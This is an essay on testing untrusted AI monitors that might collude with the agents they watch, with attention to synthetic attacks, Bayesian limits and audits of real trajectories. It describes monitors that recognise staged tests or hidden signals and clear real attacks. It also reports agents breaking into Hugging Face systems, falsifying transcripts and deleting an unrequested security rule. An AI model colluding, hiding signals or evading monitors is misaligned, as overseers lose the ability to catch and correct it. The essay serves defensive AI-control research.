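# Validating untrusted AI monitors without synthetic attack inputs

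## What an untrusted monitor is and why one might test it without fabricated attacks

AI companies increasingly give internal work, including safety research and the training of new models, to AI agents, and use other AI models to monitor them. A monitor reads the record of an agent's task and either flags it for review or clears it. Developers test monitors mainly with synthetic attacks, which are records fabricated to contain misconduct, and count how many the monitor flags. But the monitor is often as powerful as the agent, and is sometimes a copy of the same model. A monitor inclined to protect a fellow model would have good reason to behave well in a test, so anyone who has to vouch for such a monitor would want evidence that does not depend on fabricated attacks.

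### From agent to reviewer

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up the access rules on a company's cloud account. The agent reads files, reasons about them and runs commands, and deletes a security rule that nobody asked it to touch. The agent's trajectory is everything it saw, reasoned and did during the task. An offline monitor reads the trajectory after the agent has acted, so a flag can lead to repair and investigation but cannot prevent the deletion. Human reviewers judge whether flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do, but a person will probably never look at a trajectory that the monitor clears.

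In practice, there are more steps between a flag and a human reviewer. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two offline monitors, both built on the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's outputs, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the agent's inputs. A second stage then discards common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. The monitor that reads both inputs and outputs flags about 1% of the internal traffic it sees, and the second stage drops 95% of those flags, which leaves roughly one exchange in 2,000. A reviewer therefore sees a real attack only if the monitor flags it and the second stage keeps it.

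### Trust, collusion and the counting of misses

Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them, divide models into trusted and untrusted. A trusted model is one they judge unlikely to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, because it is too weak or they understand it well enough. An untrusted model is capable enough that nobody can rule out deliberate misconduct. An honest model can still count as untrusted, because the label reflects the available evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges in *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* that the field has no way so far to establish trust, and that developers often use one instance of a possibly misaligned model to oversee another.

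Collusion means that a monitor knowingly clears an attack by the agent it watches. The two models don't need to have communicated beforehand.

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks it flags, and the attacks it clears are called misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories it flags. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor clears | Total |
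|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless trajectories | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Reviewers receive 116 flagged trajectories, of which about one in seven is a real attack. They can estimate the false-positive rate fairly well from ordinary traffic, because attacks are so rare that they hardly affect the count. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on the 4 missed attacks in the top row, which are among the 9,904 trajectories that the monitor cleared. A table like this also doesn't show why the monitor cleared them, since a miss is counted in the same cell whether an honest monitor failed to understand the attack or a colluding monitor understood it and let it through.

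### Why developers use monitors they cannot trust

A weaker model may not understand the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) says it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a human to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. A small model that reads the output of a large one may be in the same position, so the monitor is often a strong model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory where the monitor is itself a frontier-capability model, which runs at maximum reasoning effort in some deployments.

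The evidence for this choice is mixed. In the same 2025 work, OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, to monitor a more advanced reasoning model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o was very good at catching attempts to cheat on the unit tests, largely because the agent stated its intentions in its reasoning. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught far less. OpenAI then penalised the agent whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The agent still cheated, though less often, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In that last experiment the monitor saw the reasoning but not the actions, so the result probably understates how much a working monitor would catch. A weaker model can evidently monitor a stronger one that reasons openly. When an agent conceals its purpose, developers want a monitor strong enough to judge the work itself,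 but such a monitor might collude with the agent.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) assesses what the two companies publish and reports that both rely on synthetic attacks to judge how well their offline monitoring works.

Anthropic published more detailed numbers in its April risk update. The monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged conversations from each of three deliberately misaligned models, 96% to 97% of attack conversations from one test environment, and 72% of single passages of fabricated reasoning. The monitor that reads both sides flagged every synthetic trajectory showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, compared with 92% for an earlier version that did not reason before giving its verdict. However, it flagged almost nothing against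 the best strategy an outside tester devised. Anthropic concludes that sensitivity is likely high, but that an agent that knew certain strategies could make it very low.

Anthropic also looked directly for collusion by investigating whether Claude models used as graders and monitors during training and evaluation had covered for Mythos Preview, a broader question than offline monitoring. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen without relying on any model's score, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also staged small tests in which a misaligned monitor might be tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The manual reading is stronger evidence than the staged tests because a model generated the test cases, Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, and Anthropic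 says the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

OpenAI's published evidence relies more on real events. GovAI notes OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged, but objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes building tests from the company's own incidents and rerunning past cases of misbehaviour under new safeguards. Staff of METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks on each company's monitoring and found new weaknesses in both.

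GovAI's main complaint is that Anthropic does not report how many synthetic attacks reach a human after the later steps of its pipeline. A high flag rate at the first stage is worth little if a later filter discards the flag. The April update contains one small test of this, in which Anthropic inserted five staged trajectories into a day's traffic and the second stage surfaced four. The complaint still largely stands, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99% (the exact 95% interval). Anthropic also ran no such test for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity.

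GovAI makes five recommendations:

1. Companies should report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. They should report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends on to human review.
3. They should report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.
4. They should report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. They should make sure that synthetic attacks resemble hypothetical real ones, because the figures on review and escalation are informative only if they do.

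Coverage comes first because a monitor's sensitivity is zero for trajectories it never reads. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not currently disclose the share of internal agent activity they monitor. Anthropic's April update partly discloses this, giving sampling rates for separate streams of traffic and stating that its monitoring as a whole covers the majority of agentic use. OpenAI's monitors missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the attack occurred. Anthropic has since extended its coverage to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Tests on synthetic attacks would not have exposed these gaps, because in such tests the monitor is always given the trajectories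 to read.

### The case against fabricated attacks

A monitor may recognise that a case is fabricated. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that a model capable of deception and aware of being evaluated may appear benign in the test and act differently once deployed. The warning is about models in general, which includes monitors. Synthetic attacks can also contain signs of how they were made. A common way to make one is to instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the record. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that models instructed in this way often write about their "side task", a phrase that nothing in the instructions shown to the monitor explains, and that monitors often quote it in their verdicts. The phrase makes the attack too easy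 for an honest monitor to catch, and it would let a colluding monitor identify the case as a test.

Test results can mislead if the cases do not resemble real attacks, even when the monitor treats every case as real. Griffin and colleagues measured this effect on a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. They kept the agent, deployment scenario and tasks fixed and varied only how they produced the attacks. The miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% on one family of tasks (the 95% interval for the upper figure was roughly 11% to 37%) and from zero to about 16% on a second. A tester who had used only the simplest attacks from earlier work would have found a miss rate of at most 0.5% on either family, and might have declared the monitor robust.

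Griffin and colleagues argue that none of these figures predicts performance in deployment without a separate argument for why the fabricated cases are informative about real ones, and that no convincing argument of this kind exists yet. Making the attacks as hard as possible, to be cautious, does not solve the problem, because a developer can dismiss a high miss rate by calling the attacks unrealistic. If the tester uses gentler attacks, a low miss rate provides little reassurance. They also cite a real incident at Anthropic in which the agent's reasoning contained a misreading of its situation that, as far as they know, no published set of attacks had reproduced. When Anthropic later tested its offline monitoring on the incident, the monitoring flagged about 1% of the agent's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. AISI also lists the realism of simulated attackers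 among its open questions.

A developer that habitually stages emergencies may also give its models less reason to believe it about things that are true and important, such as that a person will read their report or that an emergency is real. This assumes that models learn about the habit, which is plausible because accounts of such tests are public and models train on public text. Anthropic removed details of its monitoring weaknesses from the April update partly to keep them out of future training data. The objection about trust is the most speculative one, though if it is right, the damage would be the hardest to reverse. Nobody appears to have measured the loss of trust, and models that already expect to be tested may lose little more from another test.

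### What fabricated attacks supply

The argument for synthetic attacks is that the tester created them, so knows that each one is an attack and can fill in the top row of the table directly. Testers can rarely do this with real logs. In the illustrative counts above, four of the 9,904 cleared trajectories are misses, or one in 2,476. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen cleared trajectories a week could expect to come across about one miss a year, and would need many more for a usable estimate of sensitivity.

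Some kinds of attack have no real examples. Griffin and colleagues point out that, before deployment, a tester has no record of how the particular agent misbehaves in use, and the attacks that matter most are those a developer would like to catch the first time. Fabricated cases are currently the only way to test a monitor on such attacks in advance. They are also good for finding faults, since a monitor that clears a plain, serious attack has a problem whatever the reason. AISI reports that it found vulnerabilities in every version of one Anthropic monitor it tested, which Anthropic then used to improve the next version. Such failures are solid evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence that a monitor is sound, because a colluding monitor that recognised the test would also pass.

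### Deceptive and disclosed tests

The objection about credibility applies to deceptive tests, and a synthetic test doesn't have to be deceptive. A developer can state in the monitor's instructions that some of the trajectories in its queue are staged, without saying which. Baggage screeners similarly know that test images of weapons will appear among the real bags. Since the developer has told the monitor nothing false, the developer's credibility on other matters should suffer less.

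Telling the monitor that some attacks are staged might even discourage collusion if it cannot tell them from real ones, because it would risk being caught each time it cleared an attack. But disclosure does not make staged attacks harder to distinguish. They are still synthetic, so they may carry traces of how they were made and may differ from attacks an agent would really attempt. Labelling each staged case would be more candid, but the test would then measure only whether the monitor can recognize misconduct, not how it would treat a case it believed to be real.

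## What a test must show when the monitor may be colluding

The strength of a passed test as evidence against collusion depends mainly on how likely a colluding monitor would be to mistake a staged attack for a real one.

### Two monitors with the same test results

Imagine two monitors with equal abilities. The honest one flags every attack it understands. The colluding one gives the same verdicts with a single exception: it clears an attack when it believes the attack is real. A tester who doesn't know which of them the developer has installed shows it staged attacks mixed with harmless work. The argument then has three steps:

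1. If the colluding monitor recognises every staged attack as staged, the test contains no case on which the two monitors differ.
2. Whatever results the tester gets, both monitors would have produced them with the same probability.
3. The results therefore give no reason to favour one monitor over the other, and more cases of the same kind don't help.

A test would distinguish a colluding monitor from an honest one if the colluding monitor believed the attack was real, even if it was fabricated. A real attack would not distinguish them if the colluding monitor suspected it was a test.

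Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version for any model whose behaviour can depend on a cue correlated with testing. Suppose two policies, or rules for how a model responds, agree on everything the evaluator observes and differ elsewhere. Any given set of test results is then equally likely under both policies, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart better than chance. In statistical terms, honesty is not identifiable from such data, which means that even an unlimited amount of it would not show whether the model is honest. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the interesting question is whether real models have policies like these.

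Models that behave well in tests but differently in deployment are easy to build. In one of Santos-Grueiro's simulations, an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails look sparse. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the two agents failed about equally often in the tests (0.009% and 0.008%). In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48% of the time. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one answer when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model gave the answer it was trained to give for each setting on every new prompt.

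Santos-Grueiro designed both systems to switch, so they don't show that a monitor would learn to switch on its own. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts a more relevant Anthropic study of a working model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations but often recognised internally that it was being evaluated. It misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition.

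### What thirty passes are worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for how much evidence should change a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the tester starts with a 20% probability that the monitor colludes. If colluding and non-colluding monitors would both flag every staged case, then under Bayes' rule the probability is still 20% after 100 passes.

Now suppose a colluding monitor takes each staged attack for real with probability 0.1, and clears it when it does. It passes one case with probability 0.9, and 30 independent cases with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. An honest monitor that flags every attack passes all 30 for certain. The probability of collusion after 30 passes is therefore

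0.2 × 0.042 / (0.2 × 0.042 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. In general, with a prior probability p and a chance q that the colluding monitor takes a staged case for real and clears it, the probability after n passes is p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p]. The result is very sensitive to q:

| Chance q per staged attack | Probability of collusion after 30 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
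| 0.001 | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| 0.01 | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | less than 0.001% |

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) finds the same dependence for hidden behaviour in general. If each test case has probability q of triggering the behaviour, a tester needs roughly 3/q cases for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. That is 30 cases when q is 0.1 and 2,996 when q is 0.001. Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the tester's error. For a monitor that would miss every real attack if it colluded and none if it were honest, the average error in the estimated miss rate, in the worse of those two cases, is at least a quarter of (1 − q)^n after n test cases. When q is zero, that is 25 percentage points, however long the test.

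The 1% figure rests on several assumptions, and the 20% prior is one of the less troublesome. A prior of 5% would give 0.2% after 30 passes, and a prior of 50% would give 4%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a way to avoid choosing a single prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst result. An assessor who could justify only a range of 5% to 50% would report 4%.

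The value of q is much more doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Anthropic's two offline monitors, and the newest model in each commercial family did better than its predecessors. But in a separate comparison, six of the models classified coding transcripts from real use as evaluations about half the time. A colluding monitor that made this mistake would flag many real attacks.

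None of this gives a value of q for a monitor. Many of the evaluation transcripts were benchmark questions rather than staged attacks, and asking a model directly about testing may make it suspicious. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested, and a colluding monitor would have a motive to understate what it recognises. Knowing q would not be enough either, because a cautious monitor might clear only some of the attacks it took for real. If it cleared half of them, 30 passes would leave the probability of collusion at 5% instead of 1%.

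The weakest assumption is probably that the cases are independent. Staged attacks from one source tend to share features, so a monitor that recognises one as staged may recognise them all. Suppose a colluding monitor recognises the whole batch with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the whole batch for real. Thirty passes then reduce the probability of collusion only from 20% to 18%, and a thousand passes reduce it no further. Li and colleagues found one such shared feature in real-use transcripts, where the identity of the model that generated a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

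Correlation between tests can also weaken the evidence when engineers assess safety-critical software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if test runs may be correlated and the assessor starts with too little confidence in the software's reliability, a long run without failures can eventually lower that confidence, because it also fits an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters. A tester of monitors can reduce the problem by drawing cases from unrelated sources, though it is hard to prove that the monitor treats those sources as unrelated.

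### Incompetence and collusion

An honest monitor that cannot understand a certain kind of attack will miss it whether the attack is real or staged, so ordinary tests reveal this weakness if they include that kind of attack. They also reveal leniency that does not involve collusion. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studies monitors that judge their own work leniently, and isolates the effect by holding the judged item fixed while changing only whether the model sees it as its own. This bias does not require a plan to protect anyone, and it will also appear in a test.

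The requirement that a test include the right attacks is hard to meet. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that graded whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The judges were not looking for misconduct, and length may not be the cause, but the gap is large enough to make a tester wary of assuming that a monitor will catch long real attacks as often as it caught short staged ones.

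Where no labelled cases exist, Ameur and colleagues report a range instead of a single estimate. In one of their examples, labels are missing for the kinds of trajectory that make up 20% of the agent's work, so its success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. By the same reasoning, the range can be wider for a monitor that may collude. If it always tells real attacks from staged ones, the test includes no attacks that the monitor believes are real, and the monitor's sensitivity to real attacks could be anything from 0% to 100%.

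Santos-Grueiro distinguishes fragility, where a model accidentally depends on some regularity of the test, from strategic dependence, where it uses the regularity to pursue a different aim. A fragile monitor and a colluding one can produce the same pattern of good test results and missed attacks. The distinction affects how to fix the monitor, because more varied training may help a fragile monitor but might only teach a colluding one to recognise more tests.

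Incompetence also makes evidence of collusion harder to interpret. Suppose q is 0.1, as in the earlier example, and an honest monitor would flag 98% of staged attacks. A single miss then multiplies the odds of collusion by nearly six, offsetting about 17 passes. If an honest monitor would flag only 80%, a miss multiplies the odds by 1.4 and offsets about three passes. A tester looking for collusion should therefore use attacks that a competent monitor would almost never miss, and make the staging as hard as possible to detect.

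### Collusion with and without a message

An agent and its monitor can collude through a hidden signal. The agent leaves a mark in its output that the monitor can interpret but a human reader cannot, and the monitor clears the trajectory when it finds the mark. They can also collude without a hidden signal, using only the trajectory that the monitor has to read anyway. The monitor recognizes both the attack and that the agent is a copy of itself or shares its aims, and lets the attack through.

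Staged attacks fail differently against collusion by message and collusion by recognition. When collusion depends on a message, a fabricated attack lacks the mark a colluding agent would add, so the monitor can flag it without having to detect that it is a test. Srivastava proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal a behaviour that only a secret held in deployment can trigger. Rewriting the agent's output may destroy such a mark, and limiting the capacity of the hidden channel may leave too little room for one. Neither does much against collusion by recognition, because a rewrite that kept the monitor from understanding the attack would also keep an honest monitor from catching it.

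Collusion by recognition requires the monitor to guess what the agent wants and act on it unasked. Models do coordinate without communicating in simpler settings. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models games in which separate players do best by choosing the same option from a list. The models often matched or outperformed humans, and models from the same family agreed substantially more often. More reasoning did not help, and one model's longer deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option.

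These games were harmless, and the agreement seems to come more from shared habits than from insight into the other player. That is somewhat reassuring, because clearing an attack on purpose requires a motive as well as a habit. But a monitor has an easier task than a player in these games, because it sees what the agent has already done and only has to decide whether to cooperate. The family effect is a reason to worry most about monitors built from the same model as the agent, which are also common.

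### What can break the tie

The argument that a colluding monitor is indistinguishable from an honest one depends on three conditions. The test must contain no attack that the colluding monitor believes is real, the monitor must be able to tell staged attacks from real ones, and the tester must have no evidence except the monitor's verdicts. If any of these conditions fails, the two monitors are distinguishable in principle.

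The condition about the contents of the test doesn't apply to a real attack, as long as someone has established that it was an attack without relying on the monitor. One real attack can provide as much evidence as many staged cases. In another illustrative example, a colluding monitor would recognize a real attack as real nine times out of ten. One flag then cuts the probability of collusion from 20% to 2.4%, as much as 22 passes on staged cases in the earlier example. If the monitor clears the attack instead, and an honest monitor would miss one attack in five, the probability rises from 20% to 53%. These figures apply to a verdict given at the time of the attack, because a monitor that rereads it months later may no longer treat it as live.

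Testers may be unable to tell whether a trajectory the monitor cleared was an attack. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which assessors know that failures occurred but not which types. They compute their confidence under every possible combination of types and keep the lowest value. Testers could likewise compute their result with the trajectory counted as an attack and again with it counted as benign, then report the less favourable result.

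If the monitor's input doesn't let it distinguish tests from live cases, it must treat both alike. It then either clears staged attacks and exposes itself, or flags real ones and does no harm. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for cases where the input still carries some information about which attacks are staged. With equal numbers of staged and real attacks, the gap between the monitor's flag rates on the two is at most √(2I), where I is that information in nats. An input that always reveals whether an attack is staged carries 0.69 nats. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, a tester would have to reduce this to 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth as much. Partial concealment may work well in practice, but the bound guarantees little about it.

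When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements that told a small language model whether it was in evaluation or deployment, the model gave a valid answer in only a third of cases. Of those 960 valid answers, 959 were the one it had learned for evaluations. A colluding monitor that fell back on its test behaviour in the same way would be safe for as long as it couldn't tell evaluation from deployment. But the result may be an artefact of the training, which deliberately included more examples of evaluation than of deployment.

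Another model or a person can read the same trajectories as the monitor and may catch attacks that it cleared. Their agreement with the monitor means little if they share its blind spots or loyalties. Because it is generally impossible to tell from verdicts alone how far their errors overlap, Ameur and colleagues require a bound on the overlap from an outside source, such as human checking. Inspecting the monitor's internal activity could also provide evidence. Srivastava shows that this can get around the shortage of triggering cases, but only with a probe that detects the hidden state better than chance, and the number of samples needed quadruples each time the probe's margin over chance halves.

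Each substitute for synthetic attacks claims to supply at least one of these kinds of evidence:

| Substitute | Evidence it claims to supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases with known outcomes | A real attack with an independent label | Neither the monitor nor a model like it supplied the label |
| Replay | A limit on what the monitor can know, plus a labelled attack where the outcome is known | The monitor cannot tell a replay from live work |
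| Paraphrasing and signal jamming | A limit on what the monitor can know | The collusion depends on a message, and the changes destroy it |
| Monitors of different origin | A second witness | The monitors do not share blind spots or loyalties |
| Several weaker trusted monitors | A second witness | They can understand attacks that the stronger monitor clears |

### Whether the argument condemns all testing

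One might object that this argument must be wrong because it applies to every finite test. No such test settles how a system behaves outside it, so the same reasoning seems to count against crash tests, driving exams and trial periods at work, which are plainly useful.

The argument rules out certainty, which useful tests never supplied. Software assessors usually make a more modest claim. After enough successful tests, they are, say, 95% confident that the probability of failure on any one demand lies below a stated bound (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022). The equivalent for a monitor is a bound on the probability of collusion, like the 1% in the worked example. Santos-Grueiro likewise argues that behavioural tests remain informative, because they find concrete failures and bound how a system behaves under the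 tested conditions.

The objection does have some force against staged attacks in particular. A monitor, unlike a car in a crash test, may recognise that it is being tested. A driver who behaves well only for the examiner still demonstrates skill, but the monitor's skill is not in doubt. A tester therefore needs some reason to believe that q is above zero. Without one, the most cautious estimate after any number of passes is the prior, so staged attacks still measure competence but provide no evidence about collusion.

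The argument for using a monitor also need not rest on the bound alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely on the developer having found no problems at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. A safety case for a monitor could similarly draw on how the developer trained it, what the agent could do if the monitor approved its actions, and how soon someone would notice the damage.

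Some probability of collusion will remain after all this. In the British practice that Feakins and colleagues describe, whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The decision depends on severity as well as probability. A 1% chance of collusion may be tolerable in a monitor that looks for carelessly deleted files, but far too high in one that is the only check on an agent training its own successor.

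## Collecting real trajectories whose outcome is known independently

Real attacks are better evidence about collusion than staged ones if the tester can identify them without relying on the monitor. The main difficulty is that the attacks people find most easily are often the ones a colluding monitor would have most reason to flag.

### Building the labelled set

Labels can come from outside evidence such as a victim's complaint or a network record, from staff reports, or from people who read a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor cleared. A tester can combine them as follows:

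1. List every trajectory from a fixed period, using the records of the systems that ran the agents instead of the monitor's own log.
2. Save the monitor's original verdict on each trajectory before anyone starts labelling.
3. Gather complaints, network alerts and access records, and trace each one back to the trajectories behind it.
4. Gather staff reports, and note whether the employee had already seen the monitor's verdict.
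5. Draw a random sample of the cleared trajectories and have people read them.
6. Have people label every case without seeing the verdict, and record which source led them to it.

The list in step 1 matters because the monitor's log omits whatever the monitor never read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a pilot assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed both calls to subagents, which are agents launched by another agent, and traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An audit of cleared trajectories could not have found an attack in either.

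Outside evidence gives the most convincing labels because it starts from the damage done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19 and connected the two the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

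An OpenAI team had seen an earlier sign in late May, when an agent exchanged messages with other agents and reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. A tester who compiled only confirmed incidents at the end of June would have missed all of these signs, so unresolved alerts belong in the set as cases to investigate. Outside evidence also omits attacks that harm nobody who could notice. For example, an agent that quietly spoiled a safety experiment might cause no complaints or unusual traffic.

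Reports from staff and users depend on what people notice. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI models searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a spreadsheet macro deleted all of a user's data, and only the user's complaint revealed that ChatGPT had misread an ambiguous request. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The search found that conversation only because the user sounded distressed, and the person who might have been cheated was not part of the conversation.

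The models also found problems that users seemed not to have noticed. Including these problems captures more cases, but their labels then depend on an AI judge's opinion. If the judge and the monitor come from the same model family, those labels are no longer independent.

A random audit doesn't depend on someone first noticing a problem. If the tester draws the sample after the monitor has given its verdicts, the monitor cannot know which trajectories people will read. An audit still misses whatever its readers fail to recognise, and long trajectories are hard to read. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000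 in computing credits. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. Auditors should therefore compare a trajectory with records the agent could not alter.

### Why the misses disappear

Verification bias occurs in medical research when a patient's test result influences whether doctors check for the disease by other means. In the extreme case, doctors check only the patients who test positive, so every confirmed case is one the test caught, and its sensitivity appears to be 100% however many cases it misses. The same happens to a monitor's measured sensitivity if people investigate only the trajectories it flags.

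Staff reports can create a similar error even if staff never see the monitor's verdicts. Suppose agents carry out 40 attacks, the monitor flags 20 of them, and staff independently report 5 obvious ones.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report the attack | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Staff do not report it | 15 | 20 | 35 |

A tester who treats staff reports as the full list of real attacks sees only the top row. The monitor flagged all five of those attacks, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it actually flagged 20 of 40, or 50%. The figure is misleading mainly because the features that make an attack obvious to an employee also make it obvious to the monitor. The small number of reports is unlikely to explain the error by itself, since if staff had found five of the 40 attacks at random, the monitor would have flagged all five only 2.4% of the time.

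OpenAI claimed in March 2026 that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently. That claim has this form, and GovAI objected to it on the same grounds, without the numbers. The claim does rule out some faults, because a monitor that was broken, or that cleared every action by its fellow model, would have failed. But it is also compatible with a true sensitivity of 50%, or much lower.

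The claim is weaker still as evidence against collusion. A colluding monitor gains little by clearing an attack that an employee is likely to report anyway, and it risks exposing itself. Obvious real attacks therefore lose most of their advantage over staged ones. In the earlier example, a colluding monitor cleared nine real attacks in ten, and a single flag cut the probability of collusion from 20% to 2.4%. If a colluding monitor would clear only one obvious attack in ten, a single flag cuts the probability to about 18%, and five flags cut it to 13%.

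OpenAI could make the claim more informative by publishing the number of reports and how employees noticed each case. An attack that an engineer found after a week of investigating a failed experiment would count for much more than one that produced an error message.

### How many trajectories a tester needs

By the same arithmetic as the earlier rule of 3/q test cases, a tester who sees no misses in n independent attacks can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. This limit is about 10% for 30 attacks and about 1% for 300. If the attacks come from staff reports, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack that staff report. In the example above, the monitor flagged all five attacks, which gives an exact upper limit of 45%, but the true miss rate was 50%.

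An audit of cleared trajectories avoids this bias but needs far more cases, because almost everything the monitor clears is harmless. Suppose the 20 attacks the monitor missed are among 2 million cleared trajectories, or one in 100,000. The table shows the chance that auditors find at least one, and what they could conclude if they found none. The last column assumes they know of only 20 attacks, all flagged by the monitor.

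| Cleared trajectories read | Chance of finding at least one miss | If none found, upper limit on misses | Lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 600 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 60 | 25% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 20 | 50% |

An audit of 10,000 trajectories therefore finds nothing about 90% of the time, and such a result is consistent with almost any monitor sensitivity. Anthropic's researchers read 50 trajectories a week. At that rate, 10,000 would take about four years and 300,000 about 115 years. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every attack they read. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many trajectories.

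Testers can improve their chances of finding missed attacks by reading more of the trajectories where an attack would do the most harm. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among 20,000 trajectories in which the agent could reach passwords or live systems. If they read a random half of those, they will almost certainly find some of the misses, for the same effort as the uniform audit that finds nothing nine times out of ten. They should choose the group by what the agent had access to rather than by the monitor's suspicion scores, since a colluding monitor could give the agent's attacks the lowest scores.

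Targeting finds faults in the monitor but does little to improve the estimate of its overall sensitivity. If the auditors also read 1,000 of the remaining 1.98 million trajectories and find no attacks, the 1.98 million could still contain about 5,900 attacks. An organisation can use a targeted audit to get a useful answer about whether its monitor is missing serious attacks on live systems, but it would probably have to read too many trajectories to measure the monitor's sensitivity across all its traffic this way.

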